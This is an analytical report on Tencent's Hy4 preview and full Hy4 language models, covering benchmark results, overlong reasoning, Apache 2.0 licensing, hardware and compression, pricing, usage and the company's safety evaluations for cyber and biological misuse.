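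The gains in game development are hard to judge because Tencent gives no scores for either version. It writes "percent" here and "percentage-point" for the investment benchmark, so the 19.1% gain is probably relative. If the preview had scored 50, a relative gain of 19.1% would put the full Hy4 at about 60, while a gain of 19.1 percentage points would put it at about 69. Tencent's game developers helped improve the model, particularly its work with the game engines Unreal, Unity and Godot. If they also helped design the tests, the gains may be larger on those tests than in other studios' projects. Unlike the preview, the full version can also view screenshots of the game it is building, so some of the gain may come from this ability rather than better programming.

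For office work, Tencent published a score for the full Hy4 in WorkBuddy but none for the preview. The full model averaged 83.18, passed 96.15% of the time, and ranked first in nine of 12 scenarios among models in the mainland Chinese market. That pass rate could come from a test with as few as 26 tasks, of which the model passed 25, though the test may have been larger.

Rabyte's internal investment benchmark is the only one of these comparisons that another company ran. Keeping the tasks private makes contamination less likely but prevents others from checking how well the tasks represent an analyst's work. The size of the improvement is also unclear without the two scores. A rise from 30% to 42% would remove about a sixth of the model's failures, while a rise from 80% to 92% would remove three-fifths of them. At 42%, an investment firm would still have to check nearly everything the model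 produced, while at 92% it could start to rely on the model for routine work.

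## Tests run by outsiders

Independent testers have placed Hy4 preview in the middle of the field. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, found it about level with Kimi K3, as Tencent did. Vals AI also found it well behind GLM-5.3, whereas Tencent's experts had rated it slightly ahead. Outsiders found the full Hy4 clearly better than the preview. Results vary most on terminal work, where the preview's scores range from 8% to 85%. Much of that range comes from different versions of the same test.

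### Vals AI's index

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) combines eight benchmarks of finance, coding, legal and tax work. Six of them are private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on the questions. The index averages the benchmarks in each field and weights the fields by their share of the US economy:

$$\text{Index} = \frac{8.0\,F + 5.6\,C + 1.2\,L + 0.5\,T}{15.3}$$

Finance (*F*) therefore makes up 52% of the score, coding (*C*) 37%, legal work (*L*) 8% and tax (*T*) 3%. On 25 November the leaderboard had 43 models, including these:

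| Rank | Model | Score (%) | Cost per test | Tokens per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 70.06 | $17.94 | 31.3 million | 44 minutes |
| 15 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.88 | $6.44 | 20.1 million | 64 minutes |
| 16 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.66 | $0.66 | 43.9 million | 40 minutes |
| 18 | GLM-5.3 | 58.40 | $8.52 | 28.2 million | 64 minutes |
| 20 | Full Hy4 | 57.87 | $1.72 | 17.5 million | 52 minutes |
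| 31 | Hy4 preview | 51.28 | $1.57 | 19.2 million | 59 minutes |
| 32 | Kimi K3 | 50.95 | $7.17 | 15.3 million | 75 minutes |
| 33 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.81 | $2.50 | 43.4 million | 58 minutes |

Hy4 preview and Kimi K3 have nearly equal scores on the index, which fits Tencent's blind test, where they were also too close to separate. GLM-5.3 leads the preview by seven points. This doesn't directly contradict the blind test, because Tencent's experts judged engineering tasks and more than half of the index is finance. But it is a good reason not to assume that the preview matches GLM-5.3 outside engineering.

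The full Hy4 also did worse on the index than in Tencent's own comparison, where finance professionals rated it above Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All three score higher than it on the index. These are overall scores, so the full Hy4 could still be the best of the four in finance but weaker in other areas.

Secondhand reports give higher index scores, 53.21% for the preview and 59.35% for the full Hy4, which ranked 13th of 33 models. These scores probably come from an earlier version of the leaderboard. Both are between 1.4 and 2 points above the November scores, which suggests that Vals AI changed the tests or the scoring. The full Hy4 leads the preview by a similar margin in both sets, 6.1 points in the reports and 6.6 in November.

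### What users did with it

Agent Arena ranks models by how they perform when people use them for their own long tasks. Scores are based on whether users confirm that a task succeeded, whether they praise or complain, how well the model responds to corrections, and how reliably it uses tools. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026; roughly, "Tencent's Hy4 becomes Arena's top Chinese model, with its lab fifth in the world but the model itself 13th"), the preview ranked 25th, with a net improvement score of +1.1%. The full Hy4 scored +4.7% at first and +5.4% by 6 November, after more than 12,000 sessions.

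The preview was especially weak at running commands in Bash, a standard program for controlling a computer by text. It came 41st for reliability, and the full Hy4 came 20th. Failed commands slow down long tasks because the agent has to notice the failure, work out the cause and try again.

Agent Arena and Vals AI rank the full Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro differently. 凤凰网 reports that the full Hy4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model in Agent Arena, while Kimi K3.1 Pro leads it by three points on the Vals Index. Both results can be right. Users can reward a model for following instructions and taking corrections well, but they may also praise a report with an error they haven't noticed. A benchmark with fixed criteria is more likely to reveal the error, but it covers only the tasks its makers chose.

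Agent Arena also reported that the full Hy4 cost a median of $0.57 per task, compared with about $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its "Max" setting. No model in the ranking scored higher at the same or lower cost.

### The Terminal-Bench scores

Tencent reported that the preview scored 85.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. An aggregator lists a Vals AI run of the same version at 55.1%. Even lower scores are circulating, but they come from a much harder test.

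Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, including 28 repaired since version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Version 4.0 has 66 harder tasks (Artificial Analysis, *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*). In Artificial Analysis' tests, Tencent's previous model, Hy3, scored 64.4% on version 2.1 and 0.5% on version 4.0 (*Hy3*).

The reseller Haimaker lists a score of 19.4% for Hy4 preview on "Terminal-Bench 4" and marks it "Independent", but doesn't name the tester. Vals AI's terminal results, as reported secondhand, are 8.08% for the preview and 39.39% for the full Hy4. IntuitionLabs' *Tencent Hy4 Preview* (2026) repeats Tencent's own figure for Hy3.

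| Version | Model | Source of the score | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Hy3 | Tencent, relayed by IntuitionLabs | 70.8 |
| 2.1 | Hy3 | Artificial Analysis | 64.4 |
| 2.1 | Hy4 preview | Tencent | 85.4 |
| 2.1 | Hy4 preview | Vals AI, according to an aggregator | 55.1 |
| 4.0 | Hy3 | Artificial Analysis | 0.5 |
| 4 | Hy4 preview | Unnamed tester, listed by Haimaker | 19.4 |
| 4.0 | Hy4 preview | Vals AI, secondhand | 8.08 |
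| 4.0 | Full Hy4 | Vals AI, secondhand | 39.39 |

The two secondhand percentages in the last rows almost certainly belong to version 4.0. That version has 66 tasks, so three attempts at each make 198, and 16 and 78 successes out of 198 round to 8.08% and 39.39%. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, and no whole number of successes gives either percentage with one or three attempts at each. The scores that Vals AI publishes for the leading models on version 4.0 also fit 198 attempts.

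The scores of 8.08% and 19.4% are therefore mainly evidence that version 4.0 is hard, and they don't show that Tencent exaggerated when it reported 85.4%. The two lower scores also differ a good deal. The 19.4% score fits five attempts per task (64 successes out of 330) but not three, so it probably comes from a separate run with its own settings.

If the aggregator reported it correctly, the 55.1% score conflicts with the 85.4% score. The timing is plausible, since Vals AI used version 2.1 in its index until 25 September, four weeks after the preview came out. The two scores correspond to 49 and 76 of the 89 tasks solved, and luck can't explain a difference of 27 tasks.

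Ordinary differences between testers don't seem large enough to explain the gap either. Tencent's score for Hy3 was 6.4 points above Artificial Analysis's. On version 4.0, scores from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI differed by no more than four points for each of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Confusing versions 2.0 and 2.1 wouldn't be enough to explain it. The repairs raised most scores, but the largest gain Terminal-Bench reports is 12.1%.

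A score of 55.1% would also put the preview below Artificial Analysis's score for Hy3, a model less than half its size that did worse in Tencent's tests. The low score is therefore more likely to reflect a technical fault than the preview's ability. Such a fault would have had to spoil about 36% of the tasks that the preview solved in Tencent's run.

A fault at the company hosting Hy4 preview could explain the model's low rank for Bash reliability in Agent Arena. The model writes requests to use a tool in its own format, and Tencent's instructions for running it include a parser, a small program that turns this text into commands. If a host's parser has a bug, a correct command can arrive as ordinary text and never run. The low rank could also mean that the model makes many mistakes with commands.

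Long reasoning could have a similar effect. Haimaker lists a limit of 64,000 output tokens per request. If the model is still reasoning at that point, the host cuts it off before it has written a command. Terminal-Bench's developers found that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 were refusals or cases in which a model exceeded its output limit. They had set the time and computing limits by running the tasks with plenty of both, so that those limits wouldn't affect the scores. In version 4.0, a model that reasons too long is therefore more likely to run out of tokens than time, unless its host is unusually slow.

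Tencent's score of 85.4% may also be somewhat high, since the company chose the harness and the limits for its own model. A user with a different harness or host should expect a lower score, though probably not 30 points lower once the software works properly.

Terminal tasks also matter for the progress from the preview to the full Hy4. Terminal-Bench is one of three coding benchmarks in the Vals Index and makes up 12.2% of the total. If the secondhand scores are right, the rise of 31.3 points there added

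$$0.122 \times 31.3 \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

to the index, or nearly three-fifths of the full Hy4's gain. Some of that gain could come from repairs to the software around the model. But even with the full Hy4's terminal score, the preview would still have been about three points behind GLM-5.3.

### Long tasks and small trials

The low score on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench 2.0, 15 of 77 tasks (19.5%), is for the preview, not the full Hy4. A user named zli12321 posted it on Tencent's Hugging Face page for the preview, apparently before the full version's weights were available. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 30%. Haimaker lists almost the same score for Terminal-Bench 4, but the two benchmarks have different tasks, so the scores don't confirm each other.

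Another developer compared the preview with a second model in 36 calls covering six kinds of engineering task. The preview scored 95 out of 100 and the other model 100, IntuitionLabs reports. The only failure was an answer that broke the rules of JSON, a strict format programs use to exchange data. Such a mistake is minor in a chat but can stop an automated process that expects valid data. The developer called the comparison a smoke test, a quick check that nothing is obviously broken, and warned against drawing broad conclusions from it.

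Some apparently independent rankings repeat Tencent's numbers. According to IntuitionLabs, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the preview's 64.3 on DeepSWE beat DeepSeek V4 Pro's 62.7 and Qwen3.8 Max's 56.6. Tencent published the 64.3 itself, so the newspaper's comparison is not a second measurement. The preview trailed Kimi K3, which scored 67.5 on DeepSWE and 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but led it on SWE-bench Pro by 65.7 to 63.3. These narrow leads and deficits fit the near-tie on the Vals Index.

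### Overlong reasoning

The day after the launch, Simon Willison asked the preview to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written in code. It produced a white pelican with an orange bill on a red bicycle, with its feet on the pedals and lines behind it to suggest speed. Willison also quotes from the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer. In that passage, the model considers adding a helmet, notes that it might hide the head, and decides against it, then continues: "Maybe add sunglasses? no. Maybe add water? no."

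This is a small example of the fault Tencent admitted. Nobody had asked for a helmet or sunglasses, but the user still pays for the tokens the model used to reject them. Comparing options can also improve a drawing, though, and one passage isn't enough to tell how much of the reasoning was wasted.

The trace was also in clipped English, with missing articles and verbs, which shortens each thought but doesn't reduce the number of thoughts. Willison presumes that correct grammar adds little to hidden reasoning and uses extra tokens. Training could produce this style if it rewarded correct answers and favored shorter reasoning, since dropping "the" is an easy way to save a token. Tencent hasn't explained the style.

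In a long agent task, the user can pay for the same reasoning many times. The model writes it once, but a harness that keeps it in the task's history sends it back with every later step. Suppose a task has *n* steps, and each adds *r* tokens of reasoning and *t* tokens of results from tools. With a price of *p*<sub>out</sub> for each token written and *p*<sub>cache</sub> for each token reread from the host's stored copy, the cost is roughly

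$$n\,r\,p_{\text{out}} + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,(r+t)\,p_{\text{cache}}$$

At the launch prices IntuitionLabs lists, a 100-step task with 500 tokens of results per step costs about $0.56 if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per step, and about $1.02 if it writes 2,000. More than 40% of the increase comes from rereading earlier reasoning. Some harnesses delete old reasoning, which avoids that cost but can make the model work things out again.

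The extra reasoning also takes time. At 50 tokens per second, the model in this example would need 33 minutes to write the shorter reasoning and 67 minutes to write the longer, so only the shorter run could finish under a one-hour limit.

Outside measurements don't show that the preview is unusually slow or wordy for its class. On the Vals Index, 12 of the 43 models took longer per test than the preview. It used about a third fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 and finished slightly sooner. It used more tokens than Kimi K3 but took 16 minutes less.

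These token counts are a poor measure of reasoning, however, because most of the tokens must be text that the model reread. If Vals AI paid the launch prices, the $1.57 cost for 19.2 million tokens could have covered at most about 310,000 output tokens, or 1.6% of the total. A model that took fewer steps than its rivals could reason twice as long and still have a typical total.

In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Hy3*, Tencent's previous model, Hy3, generated 46,000 tokens per task, including 36,000 for reasoning, while GLM-5.3 generated 71,000, including 49,000 for reasoning. Hy3 cost $0.07 per task and GLM-5.3 cost $2.01. GLM-5.3 generated only about one and a half times as many tokens, so most of the difference in cost came from its higher prices and the input it processed.

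Artificial Analysis found that Hy3 typically took 34 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, twice the median for open-weight models of similar size. Tencent's models may therefore have already been producing long reasoning before Hy4, although a slow host would also delay the answer.

The full Hy4 scored higher than the preview on the Vals Index while using 9% fewer tokens and taking 13% less time, but it cost 10% more per test. One user still complained of long waits in November. According to Yicai Global, Tencent's team said in its Reddit session that Hy4 still had significant room for improvement, especially in post-training.

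Over-checking is harder to measure because checking is often useful. *Hy4 two games 185 steps and 51 tests it wrote itself*, by the AI hosting company GMI Cloud, describes a trial in which Hy4 built two games. Fifty-one tests may be excessive for two small projects, depending on how many found a fault or covered something new. GMI Cloud calls the model only "Hy4", so the trial may not have used the preview.

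A model can also run many checks and still miss the most obvious one. In 极客公园's trial, a drone-racing game opened as a blank page. More checks of the code might not have helped, because the model needed to open the finished file as a user would.

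## Licence, cost and use in practice

Anyone may download Hy4 preview, change it and sell the result without paying Tencent. Running even the 8-bit version takes eight large data-centre processors, but a fairly long agent session through a hosted service costs about 37 cents.

### What the licence allows

Tencent released the model under Apache 2.0, a licence long used for ordinary software. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) lets people anywhere in the world copy, change and distribute the licensed work free of charge. The permission doesn't expire, and Tencent can't withdraw it. It also covers any Tencent patents that the model would infringe. Users who file a patent lawsuit over the model lose the patent permission but may still copy the model.

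An insurer that trains the model further on its old claims and sells the new version to other insurers has to include the licence, keep Tencent's notices and mark the files it changed. It may set its own terms for its changes, and it doesn't have to publish the claims or its training code. It may say that the product comes from Hy4 preview, but it can't otherwise use Tencent's trademarks. If the product gives a wrong answer about a claim, the licence excludes Tencent's liability as far as the law allows. The rules about notices apply only when the insurer gives others a copy of the model, not when it keeps the model on its own servers and sells only the answers.

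Hy3 preview had stricter terms. Its model card, Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, puts it under the company's own Hy Community License, which allows commercial use with restrictions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Hy3-preview*. Some of these restrictions were geographical. Users understood that they could not use Hy3 preview in the European Union, and a similar licence that Tencent (2025) wrote for an image model excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

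Hy4 preview uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no territorial limits. Tencent switched to this licence in July with the finished Hy3, and the Hugging Face user ilintar thanked the company for "removing the EU license blocks". VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* describes the change as a significant reversal and reports that the old limits had held back adoption. Tencent has since worked with the South Korean e-commerce company Cafe24 to offer Hy3 in that country.

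Hy4 preview's licence terms are simpler than those of some rivals. According to IntuitionLabs, a business that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once the combined revenue of the business and its affiliates passes $20 million in 12 months. Internal use is exempt, so the rule mainly affects hosting companies. GLM-5.3 reportedly also has a custom licence. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0.

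### How far it is open-source

Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence, but it applies only to what Tencent has published. The licence defines the source form of a work as "the preferred form for making modifications". For adjusting the finished model, that form is the weights, and Tencent also supplies tools and a guide for training them further. But retraining the model from scratch without a particular group of texts would require the training data and the original training code, which Tencent hasn't released and Apache 2.0 doesn't require it to release.

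Tencent has also published less of Hy4 preview than of its predecessor. It released the base model of Hy3 preview, which had been pre-trained but not post-trained. The Hy4 preview card lists only the finished model, at two levels of precision. Researchers who want to try their own post-training therefore have to start from a model already shaped by Tencent's, including its tendency to reason at excessive length. They also can't measure how much the larger post-training run contributed.

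### What it takes to run

Including its drafting layer, the model has 780 billion parameters, which take up 1.56 terabytes at two bytes each. Tencent's 8-bit version uses one byte per parameter, or about 780 gigabytes. Split across eight processors, this version takes up about 98 gigabytes on each, plus working memory.

| Version | Size | Share for each of eight processors | Nvidia processors with enough memory |
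|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (full precision) | 1,560 GB | 195 GB | B300 (288 GB) |
| 8-bit | 780 GB | 98 GB | H200 (141 GB), B300 |
| 4-bit | 467 GB | 58 GB | H100 (80 GB) and larger |
| Mixed, mostly 1–3 bits | 229 GB | 29 GB | H100 and larger |

Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 8-bit version. Eight standard H20s, chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, have 96 gigabytes each, so the weights would leave no practical room for anything else. Hy3 is much smaller. It takes up 598 gigabytes in full and 300 in 8-bit form, according to Willison, so four H100s can just hold the 8-bit version.

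The model needs more working memory for longer texts, because it stores at least 512 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers. At two bytes per number, a full window of about a million tokens takes 84 gigabytes, and in the usual setup every processor keeps its own copy of this data. After loading its share of the 8-bit weights, an H200 has about 43 gigabytes left, enough for roughly half a window. A B300 has 190 gigabytes left, enough for two full windows. That may be one reason the vLLM guide's example uses eight B300s.

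The model may not run well on some chips even with enough memory. On Tencent's Hugging Face page, a user asked for an 8-bit version for Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, H200 and H20. The request suggests that the published 8-bit files didn't work well on those chips, at least at first. Another user remarked that Hy4 was big, while Qwen and GLM now had models small enough for local machines.

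The full Hy4 has the same number of parameters, so it needs about as much memory as the preview.

### The compressed versions

AngelSlim, Tencent's toolkit for compressing models, has produced two smaller versions: a 4-bit file and one that averages 2.38 bits per parameter. AngelSlim's *Hy4-preview-GGUF* recommends the 4-bit file to anyone with enough memory for it. News reports gave the size of the 2.38-bit file as 214 gigabytes, but that figure is in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger. The file takes up 229 gigabytes in the units used for the other sizes here.

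Most of the saving comes from the experts, which contain nearly all the parameters. In 29 layers, AngelSlim stores two of each expert's three matrices in a format called STQ1_0. It divides the weights into groups of four, sets one weight in each group to zero and replaces the others with either +*d* or −*d*. The zero can be in four positions and the three signs have eight combinations, which makes 32 patterns, or 5 bits per group. Each block of 256 weights also shares one 16-bit value for *d*:

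$$\frac{5}{4} + \frac{16}{256} = 1.3125 \text{ bits per weight}$$

Storing weights in so few bits loses a lot of detail, and the choice of *d* makes a big difference. The existing method set *d* to the largest of the 256 weights, so one unusual value could distort all the rest. AngelSlim chose the *d* that gave the smallest overall error, giving more influence to the weights that most affect the output. On 1,200 rows of real expert weights, this cut the error by 89.7%.

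In the other 48 layers, the same two matrices get about two bits per weight. The third matrix gets about three bits in nearly every layer, because it writes directly to the residual streams and nothing later in the expert can reduce its errors. The indexer stays at 8 bits or more because it takes up very little space and a mistake there could cause the attention stage to miss an important passage.

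In a post on X, Tencent Hy, the development team's account, reported small losses on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Full precision | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | Using tools | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fixing software | 82.9 | 81.3 |
| MRCR | Finding details in long conversations | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 73.5 | 72.5 |

These are good results for a file about one-seventh the size of the original. But all four scores fell, and the loss could be greater on longer tasks, where small errors add up. If the drop on SWE-bench Multilingual came entirely from less reliable individual steps, the same change would lower the model's 31.9% on SWE-Marathon to about 28%. Tencent's post doesn't include a test of that length.

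Speed is the bigger drawback. On eight H20s, AngelSlim's smaller version generated about 20 tokens per second and processed a short prompt at 205 tokens per second. At that rate, it would need 16 minutes to process 200,000 tokens. Neither file runs on the standard version of llama.cpp, the usual program for such files, so users first have to apply AngelSlim's changes and build it themselves. Computers with less graphics memory can keep part of the model in ordinary memory, but they will run it even more slowly.

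### Prices

At launch, Tencent charged $0.834 per million input tokens and $2.501 per million output tokens. Cached input, which the host has already processed and stored, cost $0.042 per million tokens, about a twentieth of the normal input price.

The discount is important for agents because they send the history of the task again at every step. Imagine a session of 19 steps, each of which adds about 10,500 tokens to the history. The model receives 2 million input tokens in total, but only 200,000 of them are new, so the host can take 90% from its cache. If the model also writes 50,000 tokens, the session costs:

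$$1.8 \times 0.042 + 0.2 \times 0.834 + 0.05 \times 2.501 \approx \$0.37$$

Without the cache, the same session would cost $1.79. With 95% of the input cached, it would cost $0.29.

In practice, most input comes from the cache. OpenRouter's *Tencent: Hy4 preview* listed six hosts on 18 November, with cached shares of 92–94%. Customers paid an average of $0.09–0.11 per million input tokens, depending on the host. By 2 December, OpenRouter showed a cached share of 95% at the busiest host and an average input price of about $0.08.

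Hy4 preview is not especially cheap at list price. Artificial Analysis gives median prices of $0.51 for input and $1.84 for output among models comparable to Hy3 preview. Hy3 preview costs $0.063 and $0.21, so the session above would cost about six cents with it. Hy4 preview costs about 12 times as much as Hy3 preview, with a little over twice as many active parameters.

The cost of a job depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which varies between models. In Vals AI's tests, Hy4 preview cost less than a quarter as much as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, the two rivals Tencent chose for its blind test. But it cost more than twice as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored higher.

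For professional work, these price differences are small compared with the cost of checking the result. At $60 an hour, 37 cents pays for 22 seconds of a person's time. A model that costs a dollar more per session would be the better buy if it saved its user more than a minute of corrections.

Running the downloaded weights saves money only with heavy use. Assuming a suitable eight-processor server rents for $30 an hour, though real prices vary widely, a company would have to run about 80 of these sessions every hour to match the price of the hosted service. A company with less work would need another reason to run its own copy, such as keeping its data private or training its own version.

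### Access and hosts

Programmers can use the model in other companies' tools as well as in Tencent's own products. IntuitionLabs notes that Tencent's TokenHub accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so a program written for either company's models needs few changes to use Hy4.

In November, the six hosts on OpenRouter generated between 24 and 71 tokens per second from the same weights. One host charged 25% more than Tencent's launch price but started answering in 0.78 seconds, the shortest wait of the six. It handled 4.7% of the tokens.

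By 2 December, only Tencent Cloud and SiliconFlow, another hosting company, still offered the preview on OpenRouter. The other four had dropped it within two weeks, probably because the weights of the full Hy4 had come out in the meantime. The limit on one answer had also risen from 64,000 tokens to 262,144, so the model was less likely to reach it before it finished reasoning.

The Apache licence lets Europeans use the model, but in both snapshots OpenRouter had no way to keep requests to it within the EU. A company that can't send its data outside the EU would have to find a host there or run the weights itself.

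### How much people use it

Tencent made Hy4 preview free in WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy for its first two weeks and extended free access to Hy3 there until 30 September. Free access brings in users and feedback but makes usage figures hard to interpret, because people try things they wouldn't pay for and have little reason to stop an agent that is wasting tokens. The twentyfold growth in daily tokens that Tencent reported for Hy3 preview is therefore weak evidence of quality unless much of that use was paid.

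After the two free weeks, CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy users could still use Hy3 at no charge for most of September. The share who paid for Hy4 preview anyway would measure its value to them much better than the total from the free period.

OpenRouter's figures are more useful in this respect because it charged for the model, whereas Hy3 had been free there until 21 July. In a copy of its page from early September, the second-largest user was an agent program with more than 40 built-in tools. It had processed 33.2 billion tokens, equal to only about 16,000 sessions like the one above. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had used 4.94 billion tokens. Two others near the top, Portkey AI and One API, pass on requests from other programs, so their totals don't show what people used the model for.

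The copy also shows that the five largest programs accounted for 17 billion of the 19.7 billion tokens, or 86%, in the period its chart covered. The total could therefore change sharply if one of them switched to another model.

The high cached share also suggests use by agents. In the example above, a session takes 19 steps to reach a cached share of 90% and 39 to reach 95%. Real sessions vary, and a host can also cache instructions that many users share, but short, unrelated questions would rarely produce such a high share.

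Hugging Face counted 2,123 downloads of the main version in one month, and 43 of the compressed files. These figures exclude downloads from the three Chinese sites that also offer the model, and a hosting company can serve thousands of people from a single download. Low numbers are to be expected for a model this large.

### American companies and Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to a Hugging Face report cited by IntuitionLabs. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the spread of these models among large and small American companies. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs cite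 Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples.

The chairs nevertheless consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. Their recommendations concern Chinese open-weight models in general, a category that includes Hy4 preview.

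The strength of the security argument depends partly on where the model runs. A company that uses Tencent Cloud sends its prompts and files to Tencent. If the company runs the weights on its own servers and blocks outside connections, its data stays in-house, and Tencent can't switch the model off or change it. But the company can't tell from the weights alone whether training left the model with hidden or unsafe behaviour.

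The warning about removal also matters more for some users than others. A programmer who uses Hy4 preview through OpenRouter can switch to another model by changing a line in the settings, then testing that everything still works. The insurer that trained its own version would have to train a different model, check the results again and replace every copy it had sold. The freedom to build on the weights is a large part of their appeal, but switching models becomes harder as a company builds more on them.

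## Safety testing and the risk of misuse

Hy4 preview's model card has no results on whether the model could help someone do harm. For the full Hy4, Tencent restricted part of the training data, had its own specialists look for dangerous abilities, and published a safety evaluation card along with the weights. But the preview's weights are still available, and Tencent cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

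### What the preview's card covers

Tencent lists two known limitations on the model card, overlong reasoning and excessive checking, and both are about performance. The card includes no test results on whether the model gives useful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how often it refuses harmful requests, or whether it stays within its instructions when it works as an agent. Tencent may have tested these things before the release, but a company using the card to decide whether to adopt the model wouldn't see the results.

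Tencent mentions on the card that security experts were among the staff who helped build training data from their own work. Such experts defend systems, but many also attack them, with the owner's permission, to find weak points before criminals do. Tencent doesn't specify on the card which kind of work the data came from. The restriction to defensive material that it announced in November was for the full version.

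Tencent promotes the model's ability to plan and debug for hours, which attackers could also use. The company also claims that the preview contributed to its own development. If true, that would be a reason for more testing before release.

### What the CyberGym score means

Hy4 preview reportedly scored 78.4% on CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built from 1,507 real security flaws, all since fixed, in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of each flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. It succeeds if the input crashes the old program but not the repaired one.

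Security researchers call such an input a proof of concept because it shows that the flaw is real. If the test used all the tasks, the preview produced one for about 1,180 flaws, with a 95% margin of error of roughly two percentage points. The harness and the number of attempts could change the score by much more than that.

The 78% score doesn't measure how often the model could break into real computers. The agent is given a description of the flaw, which someone searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. Crashing a program is also much easier than taking control of it, and an attacker still has to reach the target and avoid detection. Because the flaws and their fixes are public, the model's training data may have included some of the answers.

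Even so, the skill is relevant to real attacks. Many organisations take weeks to install a security fix after its release, and an attacker who studies the fix in the meantime has roughly the information that CyberGym gives the agent. Software maintainers need the same skill. They often receive more reports of flaws than they can check, and a working demonstration lets them confirm a report and later test their repair.

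The risk the preview added depends on which models people could already download. If Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 were about as good at the same tasks, a competent attacker gained little from a third model. Z.ai had presented GLM-5.3 partly as a cybersecurity update, so the preview was not the only open-weight model with abilities in this field.

### Limits on the full Hy4's hacking ability

Tencent limited the full Hy4's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content to make the model less useful for cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). According to 智东西, the team kept data on writing proofs of concept and repairing flaws, but left out material on exploiting flaws, penetrating systems, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code).

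Tencent therefore kept the skill that CyberGym measures. The full Hy4 could match or beat the preview on that benchmark even if the restriction worked as Tencent intended. A better test would measure whether each version can use a known flaw to take control of a system, given the same harness and number of attempts in an isolated environment.

The restriction on training probably also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills. Analysts reverse engineer malware to find out what it does, and companies hire specialists to try to penetrate their networks.

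Reports differ on how much the restriction achieved. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reports that Tencent removed the model's hacking abilities and kept its defensive ones. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, makes the same claim. According to 智东西, Tencent had the more modest aim of not improving the model's offensive abilities.

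The modest version is more credible. A model can learn about attacks from ordinary programming texts, and 智东西 doesn't specify whether the restriction applied to pre-training as well as to later stages. General skill also helps with attacks, much of which are carried out in a terminal. If the secondhand Terminal-Bench results are right, the full Hy4 is far better than the preview at hard terminal tasks. And if Tencent built the full version by training the preview further, leaving material out of the later stages wouldn't erase what the model had already learned.

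Tencent's security specialists tested the full Hy4 and found no sign of a heightened risk that people could use it to hack software or get around protections, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting. The meaning of this finding depends heavily on the baseline for comparison, which could be the preview, rival open-weight models, or a search engine.

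A negative result also depends on how hard the testers tried. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* still compatible with that at the 95% level is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 failed attempts, an attack's true success rate could still be almost 10%, and an attacker with a copy of the model can try thousands of times. Tencent's specialists presumably have the skills to run a demanding test, but they were judging their employer's product.

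### Biological risks

For biology, 智东西 describes an evaluation but no restriction on training data. Tencent's in-house experts reviewed records of the full Hy4's work on biological tasks. They found that it had a strong grasp of basic biology but a limited ability to turn this into workable experimental plans. It was clearly behind the leading models at designing open-ended experiments. Tencent did not find that the model significantly lowers the barrier to causing biological or chemical harm.

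*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) says that Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training data to reduce misuse in both cyberattacks and harmful biological research. Limiting data on hacking would do little to prevent biological misuse, so the case for biological safety rests mainly on the experts' review.

Tencent was right to look at experimental plans as well as knowledge. The preview's 92.3% on GPQA Diamond shows that it can answer hard science questions, but someone who wants to cause harm also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model raises the risk most if it helps with steps that would otherwise stop that person.

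BigGo Finance reports Tencent's conclusion in stronger terms, describing the model's biological abilities as "far below high-risk thresholds", but doesn't specify the thresholds. A developer can set a threshold using test scores or by comparing how far novices get with and without the model. The second method is slower and more expensive but comes closer to measuring the actual danger.

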